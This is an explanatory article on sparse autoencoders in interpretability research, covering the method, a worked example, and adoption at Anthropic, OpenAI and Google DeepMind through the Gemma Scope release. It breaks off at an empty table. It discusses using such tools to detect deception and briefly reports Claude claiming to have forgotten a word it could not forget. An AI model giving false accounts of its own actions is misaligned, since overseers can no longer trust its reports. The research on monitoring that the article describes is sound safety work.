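# Sparse autoencoders in AI safety research: adoption across labs from 2023 to 2025 and the partial retreat

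## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what was it meant to solve?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a short list of active components from a learned set of thousands or millions, in the hope that each component stands for one concept a person can recognise. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all made SAEs a main part of their interpretability work between late 2023 and mid-2024. From early 2025, SAEs did badly in tests against simpler methods and Google DeepMind cut its investment, although other groups kept training them and they remained useful for some purposes.

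### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer.

The central vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as a running sum that each layer reads from and adds its result to, so at any depth it holds the token's original encoding plus the output of every layer so far. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which works on one token at a time. The hidden units of the MLP are the model's neurons, and an MLP typically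 has four neurons for every dimension of the residual stream.

Neurons are the obvious place to start when interpreting a model. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives us some reason to expect training to align concepts with individual neurons. This reasoning doesn't apply to the residual stream, because an engineer could rotate its coordinates and adjust the matrices that touch it without changing what the model computes.

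### Why neurons were hard to read

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early Anthropic paper on SAEs, describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this, which respond to unrelated inputs, are called polysemantic. One author scored a sample of neurons and SAE components for interpretability out of 14, without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the author could not form a hypothesis about it. Later work has found neurons easier to interpret than this.

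The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. A feature here is a concept that the model represents. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Using these directions causes interference, since one active feature makes the others look slightly active as well. If each feature is rarely active, features seldom interfere with each other, and the benefit of storing more of them can outweigh the interference.

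*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that a tiny network can store more features than it has dimensions. The researchers used artificial data with known features and trained the network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of the inputs, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The researchers thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and superposition remained a hypothesis for full-sized language models.

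Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues removed superposition by training models so sparse that only one neuron fired at a time, and the neurons still mixed meanings. This happens because a neuron that mixes meanings can predict better than one that doesn't. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for the first context, the model gets that one right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for the first two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the average loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

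### What safety researchers wanted from a list of features

Tests of a model's behaviour cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. They thought being able to go through all of its features was a promising way to achieve this, and one that might also catch dangers nobody had anticipated. They expected any model that represents the world to have features for unpleasant things such as deception, so the useful claim would be that these features play no part in certain of the model's computations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which came out shortly before the Anthropic paper, calls the goal "enumerative safety" and describes it as an ambitious dream.

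Because of superposition, neurons don't match features, so researchers can't list a model's features just by listing its neurons. They could try to train models without superposition, or take an ordinary model and learn its overlapping directions afterwards. Anthropic's team abandoned the first approach after finding that sparse models still had polysemantic neurons. The second is a known mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning, which involves finding a set of directions such that each vector in a large collection is approximately a sum of only a few of them.

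Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary learning algorithms before settling on the SAE, which they describe as a weak one. They chose it partly because it can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover structure that the language model cannot use. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as powerful as one.

### The method step by step

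An SAE takes in an activation x, a vector of n numbers, and has m latents, where m is usually much larger than n. A latent is one learned component of the SAE. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, use this word to keep the components apart from the features they may or may not match; earlier papers often call both of them features. The standard SAE of 2023 consists of two formulas and a training objective:

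Code: f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Reconstruction: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The encoder first subtracts b_dec, a learned vector that marks a centre for the activations. It multiplies the result by W_enc, a matrix with one row per latent, to get one number per latent that measures how well the activation matches that latent's row. It then adds the bias b_enc, which adjusts how strong a match must be to give a positive number. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result is the code f, a list of m numbers, most of them zero if training has gone well.

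The decoder reconstructs the activation from the code. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space for one latent, and the columns together form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each column by its latent's value, sums the results and adds b_dec back.

Training adjusts the SAE to make the average loss small and does not change the language model. The first term of the loss is the squared length of the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second term is a penalty equal to the sum of the code's entries multiplied by λ, which the researcher chooses. Researchers hold the columns of W_dec at length one, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the code and stretching the columns. Training requires no labels. Bricken and colleagues trained on about 8 billion activations from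 a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents.

Researchers want to keep the number of active latents low. The average of that number over tokens, called L0, is the usual measure of sparsity. Because a count changes in jumps, ordinary gradient-based training can't minimize it directly, so the sum ‖f‖₁ is used instead. Later designs control the count more directly.

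Sparsity trades off against accurate reconstruction. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active, which makes each code shorter to read, but more of the activation is lost. Researchers can measure how much this loss matters by replacing the true activation with the reconstruction and seeing how much worse the language model predicts text. The dictionary of 4,096 latents that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely kept 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction by this test, and their largest dictionary, with a weak penalty, kept 94.5%. They warned against relying on such percentages because recovering the last few points may require a great many rare features. The loss can be severe in large models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many groups, cites a dictionary of 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4.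 With its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### A worked example

Consider a small example with two-dimensional activations and an SAE with three latents. The decoder directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ have length one and are 120° apart, which Elhage and colleagues give as the best way to fit three equally important, equally sparse features into a plane. Both biases are zero, and λ = 0.1. The encoder is the transpose of the decoder, so row i of W_enc is dᵢ. The dot product of any direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −½.

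| Input | Matches before ReLU | Code | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2d₁ | 2, −1, −1 | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| d₁ + d₂ | ½, ½, −1 | (½, ½, 0) | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

With the input 2d₁, the two unwanted latents get negative matches, ReLU sets them to zero, and the reconstruction is perfect. With the input d₁ + d₂, each of the two directions has a match of 1 with itself and −½ with the other, so each latent comes out at half its proper value. The reconstruction is half as long as the input, and the squared error is ½² = 0.25. ReLU can remove this interference between directions when it affects a latent that should be inactive, but not when it affects one that should be active.

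The better code (1, 1, 0) would rebuild d₁ + d₂ exactly for a loss of 0.2, but the encoder has only one matrix multiplication and one ReLU to compute it with. Letting the encoder differ from the decoder helps somewhat. If rows 1 and 2 of the encoder turn 30° towards each other and grow by about 15%, the SAE reconstructs both inputs in the table without error, but the squared error on d₁ + d₃ rises from 0.25 to 0.75. In practice, researchers don't tie the encoder to the decoder, and Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar decoder directions had learned encoder rows that were further apart, which reduced the crosstalk between them.

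The same input shows the effect of λ. An empty code, with every latent at zero, has a squared error of 1 and no penalty, so its loss is 1 for any λ. The code (½, ½, 0) has a much lower loss at λ = 0.1, but at λ = 1 its loss rises to 1.25, which is worse than the empty code's.

### How latents get descriptions

Training produces numbered directions without names. To find out what latent 2,357 might represent, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages on which the latent is most active, and looks for what they have in common. This method is quick but can mislead. Sharkey and colleagues cite work on BERT, an older language model, in which people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of text the passages came from. A latent's strongest activations may also fit an interpretation better than its weaker ones. Bricken and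 colleagues found a latent for Arabic script. When it fired strongly, 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script, compared with 25% when it was barely active.

People can't read passages for millions of latents, so language models now write most of the descriptions. Anthropic adapted a method for explaining neurons, in which its model Claude saw 49 examples of text with a latent's activity marked and wrote a short explanation. In a separate session, Claude received only the explanation and about sixty new examples, and predicted how active the latent would be on them. The score was the correlation between predicted and true activity. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, released an open-source pipeline with cheaper scoring methods. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*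 (2025) used it to label 540 latents for about $50, of which $45 went on scoring.

A high score means that the description predicts when the latent fires, not that the latent matches anything the model learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their language model, trained an SAE on the scrambled version, and got a higher median score than with the real one. Many of the scrambled model's latents each fired on a single token, which made them very easy to describe. A human scorer who also considered the latents' effects on the output preferred the real model. The descriptions also have faults. *SAGE* (2025) notes that labels written in a single pass often fail for latents that respond to several distinct patterns, and *SAEExplainer* (2026) lists invented and over-general descriptions as widespread problems.

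### Probes, steering and transcoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations with labelled examples. To build one for harmful requests, they gather harmful and harmless requests, save the model's activations on each, and fit a set of weights that separates the two groups. They have to choose the concept beforehand and label data for it, while an SAE needs neither, which was a large part of its appeal. A probe also detects only correlation, so it can pick up information that the model never uses, as Sharkey and colleagues point out.

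Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations as it runs. The vector can be a difference between averages, such as the average activation on honest answers minus the average on dishonest ones, or a direction from an SAE's dictionary. Steering can also test a description of what a latent represents. Bricken and colleagues held individual latents at a high value and found that the model's text matched their interpretations of those latents.

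A transcoder has the same wide, sparse hidden layer as an SAE, but it predicts a model layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing one activation. An SAE describes what is present at a single point in the model, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder approximates that computation, so researchers can trace which latents at one layer feed which latents at the next.

### The missing ground truth

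Researchers cannot check an SAE against a list of a language model's true features, because no such list exists. Elhage and colleagues could study superposition in toy networks because they had put the features into the data themselves, and they said that real models offer nothing comparable. Researchers also have not agreed on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, which seemed too loose, or as any property that humans can understand, which would exclude concepts that a model has and people lack. They leaned towards a third definition, a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, but admitted that it was slightly circular. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that a satisfying formal definition was still elusive.

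In the worked example, with three directions 120° apart, d₁ + d₂ is the same vector as −d₃. A model might produce it by representing two concepts at once or a single concept that points directly away from d₃, and we can't tell which from the vector alone. A similar doubt arises with real dictionaries, because the number of latents for a concept can change with the dictionary's size. When Bricken and colleagues went from 512 latents to 4,096 and then 16,384, the number of latents for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) went from one to three to many more. They suspected that the larger dictionaries were splitting coarse concepts into finer ones, in which case every size gives a usable summary. A skeptic could say that the number of concepts reflected the researcher's choice of m.

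Researchers therefore used indirect measures. The Anthropic team looked for a single metric of whether an SAE was working, found none they trusted, and relied partly on inspecting latents by eye. They described themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent. A year later, Lieberum and colleagues reported that the field still had no consensus on a reliable measure of quality. Good scores for sparsity and reconstruction do not show that an SAE is working, because a dictionary with one latent for every data point would score perfectly on both and explain nothing. Finding a similar latent in a second model is more persuasive. The Anthropic team's Arabic-script latent had a counterpart, with a correlation of 0.91, in a model they had trained from a different random start. This is evidence that the latent was not an accident of one training run, though two SAEs could share a bias. Sharkey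 and colleagues consider the most demanding test to be a fair comparison with other methods on a real task, and they reported that interpretability tools had not proved consistently useful in the few such comparisons so far.

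## How did the method reach Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind?

Researchers outside the three labs published the first results with SAEs on language models, although the method is often said to have started at Anthropic in October 2023 and been copied by the other labs. Anthropic's work on superposition had prompted the search for such a method, and Anthropic credited the outside researchers. All three labs scaled the method up in the first seven months of 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also redesigned it.

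### Dictionary learning before 2023

Dictionary learning is decades older than large language models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) traces it to a 1993 paper by Mallat and Zhang and to Olshausen and Field, who proposed in 1996 that an algorithm could learn the dictionary from unlabelled data. The idea became influential in image processing, and neuroscientists used it to study the visual cortex.

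Language researchers had their own reasons to look for meaningful directions. Bricken and colleagues point to classic work by Mikolov and colleagues on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. Adding and subtracting these vectors can track relations between meanings. In 2021, a year before Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied dictionary learning to all the layers of a transformer's residual stream at once.

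*Toy Models* named dictionary learning as one of three possible ways to deal with superposition. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried a very simple version of it at Conjecture, an AI safety company. For their interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they built artificial activations from known features and found that an SAE could recover those features, contrary to some expectations. The method struggled on real models at first, though a later update reported more promising signs from a language model with a residual stream of only 16 dimensions. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, later the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, commented on the report and replicated the toy result.

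### The two papers of autumn 2023

In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and four co-authors published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which built directly on the Conjecture report. None of the five listed Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind as an affiliation. They worked on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and a typical SAE took less than an hour to train on one graphics card. In their main comparison, the SAEs had twice as many latents as the residual stream had dimensions, or 1,024 latents for the smaller model.

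"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" measured interpretability with a method OpenAI had developed for neurons, which Anthropic also adapted. GPT-4 described each latent, GPT-3.5 predicted the latent's activity from that description, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In the early layers, SAE latents scored well above the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, PCA and ICA. By layer 4 ICA did about as well, and in the last layer the SAE had almost no advantage. The scores were also modest, with the first five latents in one dictionary scoring between −0.11 and 0.57 on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation.

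A second experiment tested whether the latents affected the model's behaviour. The model read a sentence that introduced Alice and Bob, then had to complete another, such as "Alice gave a snack to". The researchers recorded the latents' values on a version with Vanessa in place of Bob, then copied some of those values into the model while it processed the original. They needed to change fewer latents than PCA components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the Vanessa version.

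However, the reconstructions lost a lot of information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. Their training method also failed to learn large dictionaries reliably for MLP layers, because many latents never activated.

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* followed on 4 October. Bricken and colleagues studied a simpler, one-layer model but trained their autoencoders on at least 160 times as many activations as Cunningham's team. In the 4,096-latent dictionary they studied most closely, 168 latents never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 almost never did. They excluded both groups from their scoring.

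The blinded scoring described earlier covered 162 latents and neurons across their whole range of activity. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons. The researchers also asked a language model to use each description to pick out the tokens that the latent or neuron made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This second test is harder to dismiss because SAE training doesn't use a latent's effects on the output. But the researchers compared latents only with neurons, and the model they studied was too simple to show whether the method would work on one that people used.

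The credits in these papers suggest that the method did not spread from Anthropic alone. Bricken and colleagues described their SAE as similar to Sharkey's, and cited the Pythia results as reassurance that their own findings would carry over to models with more layers. Cunningham and colleagues thanked Leo Gao, who later led OpenAI's SAE paper, and Arthur Conmy, who later co-led Google DeepMind's first one. Cunningham later co-authored Anthropic's paper on Claude. The researchers were a small community who read each other's drafts and sometimes changed employers. Anthropic's influence was greatest on the design, because both of the other labs took the equations in *Towards Monosemanticity* as the baseline to improve on.

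### Anthropic scales up to Claude

Anthropic's interpretability team made scaling a priority. By January 2024, according to its *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team had trained SAEs on an eight-layer model and on models with billions of parameters, where it found latents that responded to the same concept in many languages. The team asked readers to treat these results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. In its earlier experiments on networks that classify handwritten digits, the latents had looked interpretable, but the team could not tell whether they were "true features" or clusters of similar images. It said it had the same difficulty with language models.

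On 21 May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues) reported results for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. The team trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Training loss fell as a power law in computing power, which helped the team choose dictionary sizes and training lengths. However, larger dictionaries had a higher share of dead latents, which did not activate on any of 10 million tokens. The share rose from about 2% in the smallest SAE to 65% in the largest, which had around 12 million working latents.

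Many of the latents were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One responded to errors in code, such as division by zero. It fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same typo in English prose. When the researchers set it to a high value on correct code, Claude produced an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, Claude predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

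The best-known latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When Anthropic held this latent at ten times its maximum value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version steered this way, called Golden Gate Claude. The demonstration clearly showed that a latent could control a large model's behaviour, but it gave less evidence about whether SAEs steer better than other methods or whether the latent covers everything Claude represents about the bridge.

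Templeton and colleagues also found latents for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and biological weapons. In one case study, they asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, though it cannot. Raising a latent for internal conflict to twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. The researchers warned against drawing strong conclusions from the existence of such latents, because the human writing used to train models includes many stories of lies and betrayal.

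A hundred randomly chosen latents scored significantly better on interpretability than a hundred random neurons. For 82% of a random sample of latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so the SAE was not just rediscovering neurons. The researchers could show that when a chosen latent fired strongly, its concept was usually present, but they had trouble measuring how reliably a latent fired when its concept was present. A safety monitor would need latents that fire reliably, because one that missed half of all deceptive answers would be of little use.

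Templeton and colleagues made one comparison with a simpler method. They took the same few examples they had used to find a latent and subtracted the activations on negative examples from those on positive ones to get a direction. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them most strongly, and most of the directions failed to steer the model as intended. This result favours SAEs when labelled examples are very scarce. Templeton and colleagues said it did not count against probes or steering vectors in general, and that the practical advantage of SAEs remained to be seen.

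### Shrinkage and three new designs

Anthropic trained its SAEs for Claude with the standard L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the code's entries, but multiplied each entry in that sum by the length of its decoder column. This removed the need to hold the columns at length one.

The adjustment did not fix a more serious defect, called shrinkage. The L1 penalty is meant to switch off unneeded latents, but it also lowers the values of latents that should be on. Suppose an SAE has one latent, the activation is the number 1, and λ = 1. A code of f then has a loss of (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = ½, so the SAE outputs ½ when it could have reproduced the activation exactly. More generally, when only one latent is active, the value that minimizes the loss is too low by λ/2. In the previous section's worked example, where λ was 0.1, the input 2d₁ would get a slightly lower loss from a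 code of 1.95 than from the correct value of 2.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each changed how the SAE decides which latents are active. In the table, z is the encoder's output before ReLU, and ‖f‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in the code. The designs also differ slightly in their bias terms.

| Design | Code | Sparsity term in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (2023) | ReLU(z) | λ‖f‖₁ |
| Gated (Google DeepMind, April 2024) | ReLU(z_mag) where z_gate > 0, otherwise 0 | λ‖ReLU(z_gate)‖₁ |
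| TopK (OpenAI, June 2024) | the k largest entries of z, otherwise 0 | none |
| JumpReLU (Google DeepMind, July 2024) | z where z > θ, otherwise 0 | λ‖f‖₀ |

#### Gated SAEs

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) split the encoder into two parts. One part, the gate, selects which latents are active, and the other estimates their values. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer shrinks the values. To keep the SAE small, both parts use the same directions and differ only in scale and bias.

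The gate's output is either on or off, so a small change in its weights usually changes nothing and gives training no gradient to follow. The researchers therefore penalise the positive part of z_gate, the number that determines whether the gate is on. They also add a third term to the loss, which is lower when a frozen copy of the decoder can accurately reconstruct the activation from those same positive values. This term can increase the compute needed for a training step by 50%, so they compared Gated SAEs with standard ones that had 50% more latents.

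On Pythia-2.8B, Google's Gemma-7B and a one-layer model, Gated SAEs gave better reconstructions than standard SAEs with the same number of active latents, and they typically needed about half as many for similar accuracy. Shrinkage disappeared, but this accounted for only a small part of the gain. When the researchers corrected a trained standard SAE's values without changing its directions, most of the gap remained, which suggests that the L1 penalty had also caused SAEs to learn worse directions.

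Better reconstruction did not clearly make the latents easier to interpret. Blinded raters scored the Gated latents 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, a difference that could have been due to chance (p = 0.06). Rajamanoharan and colleagues noted that they had not tested whether the latents were causally meaningful steps in the model's computation.

#### TopK and GPT-4

OpenAI's design is simpler. Gao and colleagues adopted Makhzani and Frey's 2013 idea of keeping the k largest entries of the code, setting the rest to zero, and training on reconstruction error alone. Dropping the L1 penalty removes the cause of shrinkage and lets researchers set L0 directly instead of tuning λ to reach it. To test for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues froze the choice of active latents in trained SAEs and searched for the values that gave the best reconstruction. The values tended to rise in standard SAEs, as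 expected if they had been too low, but not in TopK SAEs.

OpenAI's researchers also reduced the number of dead latents, which made up as many as 90% of latents in their tests without countermeasures. They started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. With these changes, only 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and which they trained on GPT-4's activations on 40 billion tokens.

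From many smaller runs on GPT-4 they fitted a formula for the reconstruction error L, as a fraction of the variance, given n latents of which k are active:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Only the first part depends on n, and it shrinks as the dictionary grows. For k = 32 and 16 million latents, the formula gives an error of about 0.30, of which 0.20 would remain however large the dictionary became. Gao and colleagues had not expected this remaining error. One explanation they offered is that the activations contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that a sparse sum of directions cannot capture. They also found that larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

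Replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from its 16-million-latent SAE set the model back to the level of one trained with a tenth of the computing power. This implies that the latents were missing much of what separates GPT-4 from a far weaker model. The same SAE got 98.2% on the usual score, which compares the harm done by inserting the reconstruction with the harm done by setting the activation to zero. That score is less informative because zeroing the residual stream wipes out nearly everything the model has computed so far, which makes even a poor SAE look good by comparison.

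Gao and colleagues tried measures other than reconstruction and sparsity, which they argued were not the real goal. They assembled 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language, and looked for the single latent that best predicted each label. These latents beat the best single coordinates of the residual stream, but that is a weak baseline, since an ordinary linear probe can combine all the coordinates. Gao and colleagues also reported that many randomly chosen activations of their latents, especially in GPT-4, did not fit one clear meaning.

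#### JumpReLU

TopK makes every token use exactly k latents, whether the text is simple or complicated, which OpenAI's researchers thought was probably not ideal. In July 2024, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues) instead gave each latent its own threshold θ. Values below θ become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty is λ for each active latent, whatever its value, so it doesn't shrink the values.

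The difficulty is again that the count of active latents changes in jumps. For any one activation, a small change to a latent's threshold normally has no effect. Averaged over many activations it does, because a few lie just above the threshold and a small increase switches the latent off for them. Each time, the sparsity penalty falls by λ, but the SAE reconstructs that activation less well. The researchers estimate the balance between these two effects from the activations that fall within a narrow window around the threshold, and adjust the threshold accordingly.

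Google DeepMind researchers compared three new sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs, JumpReLU, Gated and TopK, on Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. With the same number of active latents, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated SAEs, and as accurately as TopK SAEs or slightly more so. Five human raters found the latents of all three about equally interpretable. The researchers called JumpReLU a "mild improvement", and Google DeepMind used it for the public Gemma Scope collection.

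Neither of Google DeepMind's papers tested whether a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction made SAEs more useful. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledged in July that it was unclear how well their interpretability scores tracked the qualities that matter for downstream tasks. This work also did not explain why concepts split as dictionaries grow, a problem that later designs such as Matryoshka SAEs tried to address.

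### What each lab hoped for in 2024

Anthropic's hopes for the method were the most closely tied to safety. Templeton and colleagues wanted interpretability to serve as a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that seemed safe in training would stay safe in use. They planned to study which latents were active during jailbreaks, which were involved when Claude gave advice on weapons, and whether SAEs could reveal that further training had made bad behaviour more likely. They were somewhat encouraged that some latents responded to images even though the SAEs had been trained only on text, since a safety test has to work in situations that differ from those it was built on.

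OpenAI's work came from its Superalignment team. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, co-authored the paper but had left by the time it appeared. Gao and colleagues hoped that better techniques and greater scale would make the remaining unclear latents interpretable. They listed three applications that still needed study: steering, detecting anomalies and tracing circuits, which are the chains of components behind a particular behaviour.

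Google DeepMind's team had similar uses in mind. Existing work on circuits covered narrow tasks, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues thought SAEs might let researchers explain a model's behaviour across everything it was trained on. They said they most wanted to see SAE dictionaries improve circuit-finding and steering. By July they were asking for evaluations based on practical tasks.

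## What did released weights and shared tools do for uptake?

Claude and GPT-4 are private models, so outside researchers could read about the latents that Anthropic and OpenAI had found in them but could not run their own experiments. On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. Independent researchers had already released SAEs for smaller models, along with free software for loading and browsing them. These releases made it much easier to start working with SAEs, and they drew researchers towards the models they covered. It is less clear whether they made the field larger, because interest was also rising for several other reasons.

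### What Gemma Scope contains

Lieberum and colleagues gave cost as the main reason for the release. A full set of SAEs is more expensive and difficult to train than a linear probe or a steering vector, and this had limited research outside industry. Most SAE work on modern models had covered only the residual stream at a single layer, which is too little for tracing how a model computes something.

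The Gemma Scope team trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B: the attention head outputs, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP. For the 27B model, they covered only the residual stream at three layers. Counting each combination of model, layer, site and dictionary size once gives 431 SAEs with about 34 million latents, though many of the latents probably overlap. The team released several versions of each combination at different sparsity levels, for a total of over 2,000 SAEs.

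Some parts of the collection serve particular research questions. For layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, it includes dictionaries in repeatedly doubled sizes, from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, so researchers can study how concepts split as dictionaries grow. The 2B model also has a set of transcoders. The team trained a few SAEs on a chat-tuned version of the 9B model and compared them with SAEs from the original model. The original model's SAEs looked somewhat worse on reconstruction error, but inserting them harmed the chat model's predictions only slightly more than inserting the chat-trained SAEs did. Users therefore had some reason to think they could apply the rest of the collection to chat models.

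Google DeepMind published the weights, the learned numbers that make up each SAE, under the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse them with credit, including commercially. The Gemma 2 models have a separate, custom licence. The release did not include the training text or the team's training code, but Lieberum and colleagues provided tutorials on loading the SAEs and on training new ones with the same JumpReLU design.

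The team used over 20% as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3, and the announcement by Lieberum and colleagues puts the figure at about 15% of the training compute for Gemma 2 9B. They also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, roughly a million times the size of English Wikipedia, so that they could train many SAEs on the same activations. They estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as running the language model again to regenerate them once.

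### The size of one SAE

The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and the smallest SAEs in the collection have 16,384 latents. The encoder and decoder each need one weight for every pair of a dimension and a latent:

2 × 2,304 × 16,384 = 75,497,472 weights

The SAE's biases and thresholds add only about 35,000 numbers to its weights. At four bytes per number, the whole SAE takes up about 300 megabytes. Lower precision halves that, and Lieberum and colleagues found that the change made a negligible difference to the results. The language model has about 2.6 billion weights, so anyone whose computer can run it can add one of these SAEs.

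Training the same SAE takes far more data than the finished file holds. The team used 4 billion tokens for SAEs of this size. Each token's activation is 2,304 four-byte numbers, so the activations total about 37 terabytes, more than 120,000 times the size of the SAE. Larger dictionaries need more text and computing. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations. Training on 8 billion tokens takes about 1.95 million batches, or about a day on those chips, even with the activations already on disk. A suite multiplies this by the number of layers, sites and sparsity levels.

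The widest Gemma Scope SAEs for the 2B model, however, each have about a million latents and 4.8 billion weights, nearly twice as many weights as the language model itself. The attention SAEs for that model take up 175 gigabytes on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, according to Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-att* page. The saving is greatest for researchers who need only one or a few of the narrower SAEs.

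### The other releases

Open SAEs appeared within 19 days of Anthropic's first paper on them, *Towards Monosemanticity*. Neel Nanda's open-source replication of the paper is dated 23 October 2023 on the *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* page of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Nanda later co-authored Gemma Scope.

In February 2024 Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, released 12 SAEs for GPT-2 small, one for the residual stream at each layer. GPT-2 small is an old and weak model, but interpretability researchers had studied it extensively. Bloom wrote in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* that an SAE with about 25,000 latents took three hours to train on 300 million tokens. A larger one had taken 20 hours the week before and might cost about $10. At that rate, each of the 12 SAEs would have cost about $1.50. Each has half as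 many weights as the small Gemma 2 SAE in the calculation above, but Bloom used less than a tenth as much text and a much smaller language model.

Bloom first attributed much of the improvement to ghost gradients, an Anthropic technique that keeps latents from going dead. Because the code was public, a reader was able to find a mistake in how it implemented the technique by the next day, even though the results looked good. After further experiments, Bloom concluded that the technique had not been working as intended and that the later layers had few dead latents because the new dictionaries were smaller.

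Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists five sets of SAEs for the model from February to July 2024, including one from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in May and one from OpenAI in June. OpenAI also published its training code. Later releases covered newer models, particularly Meta's open Llama family.

| Release | Model | What users could get |
|---|---|---|
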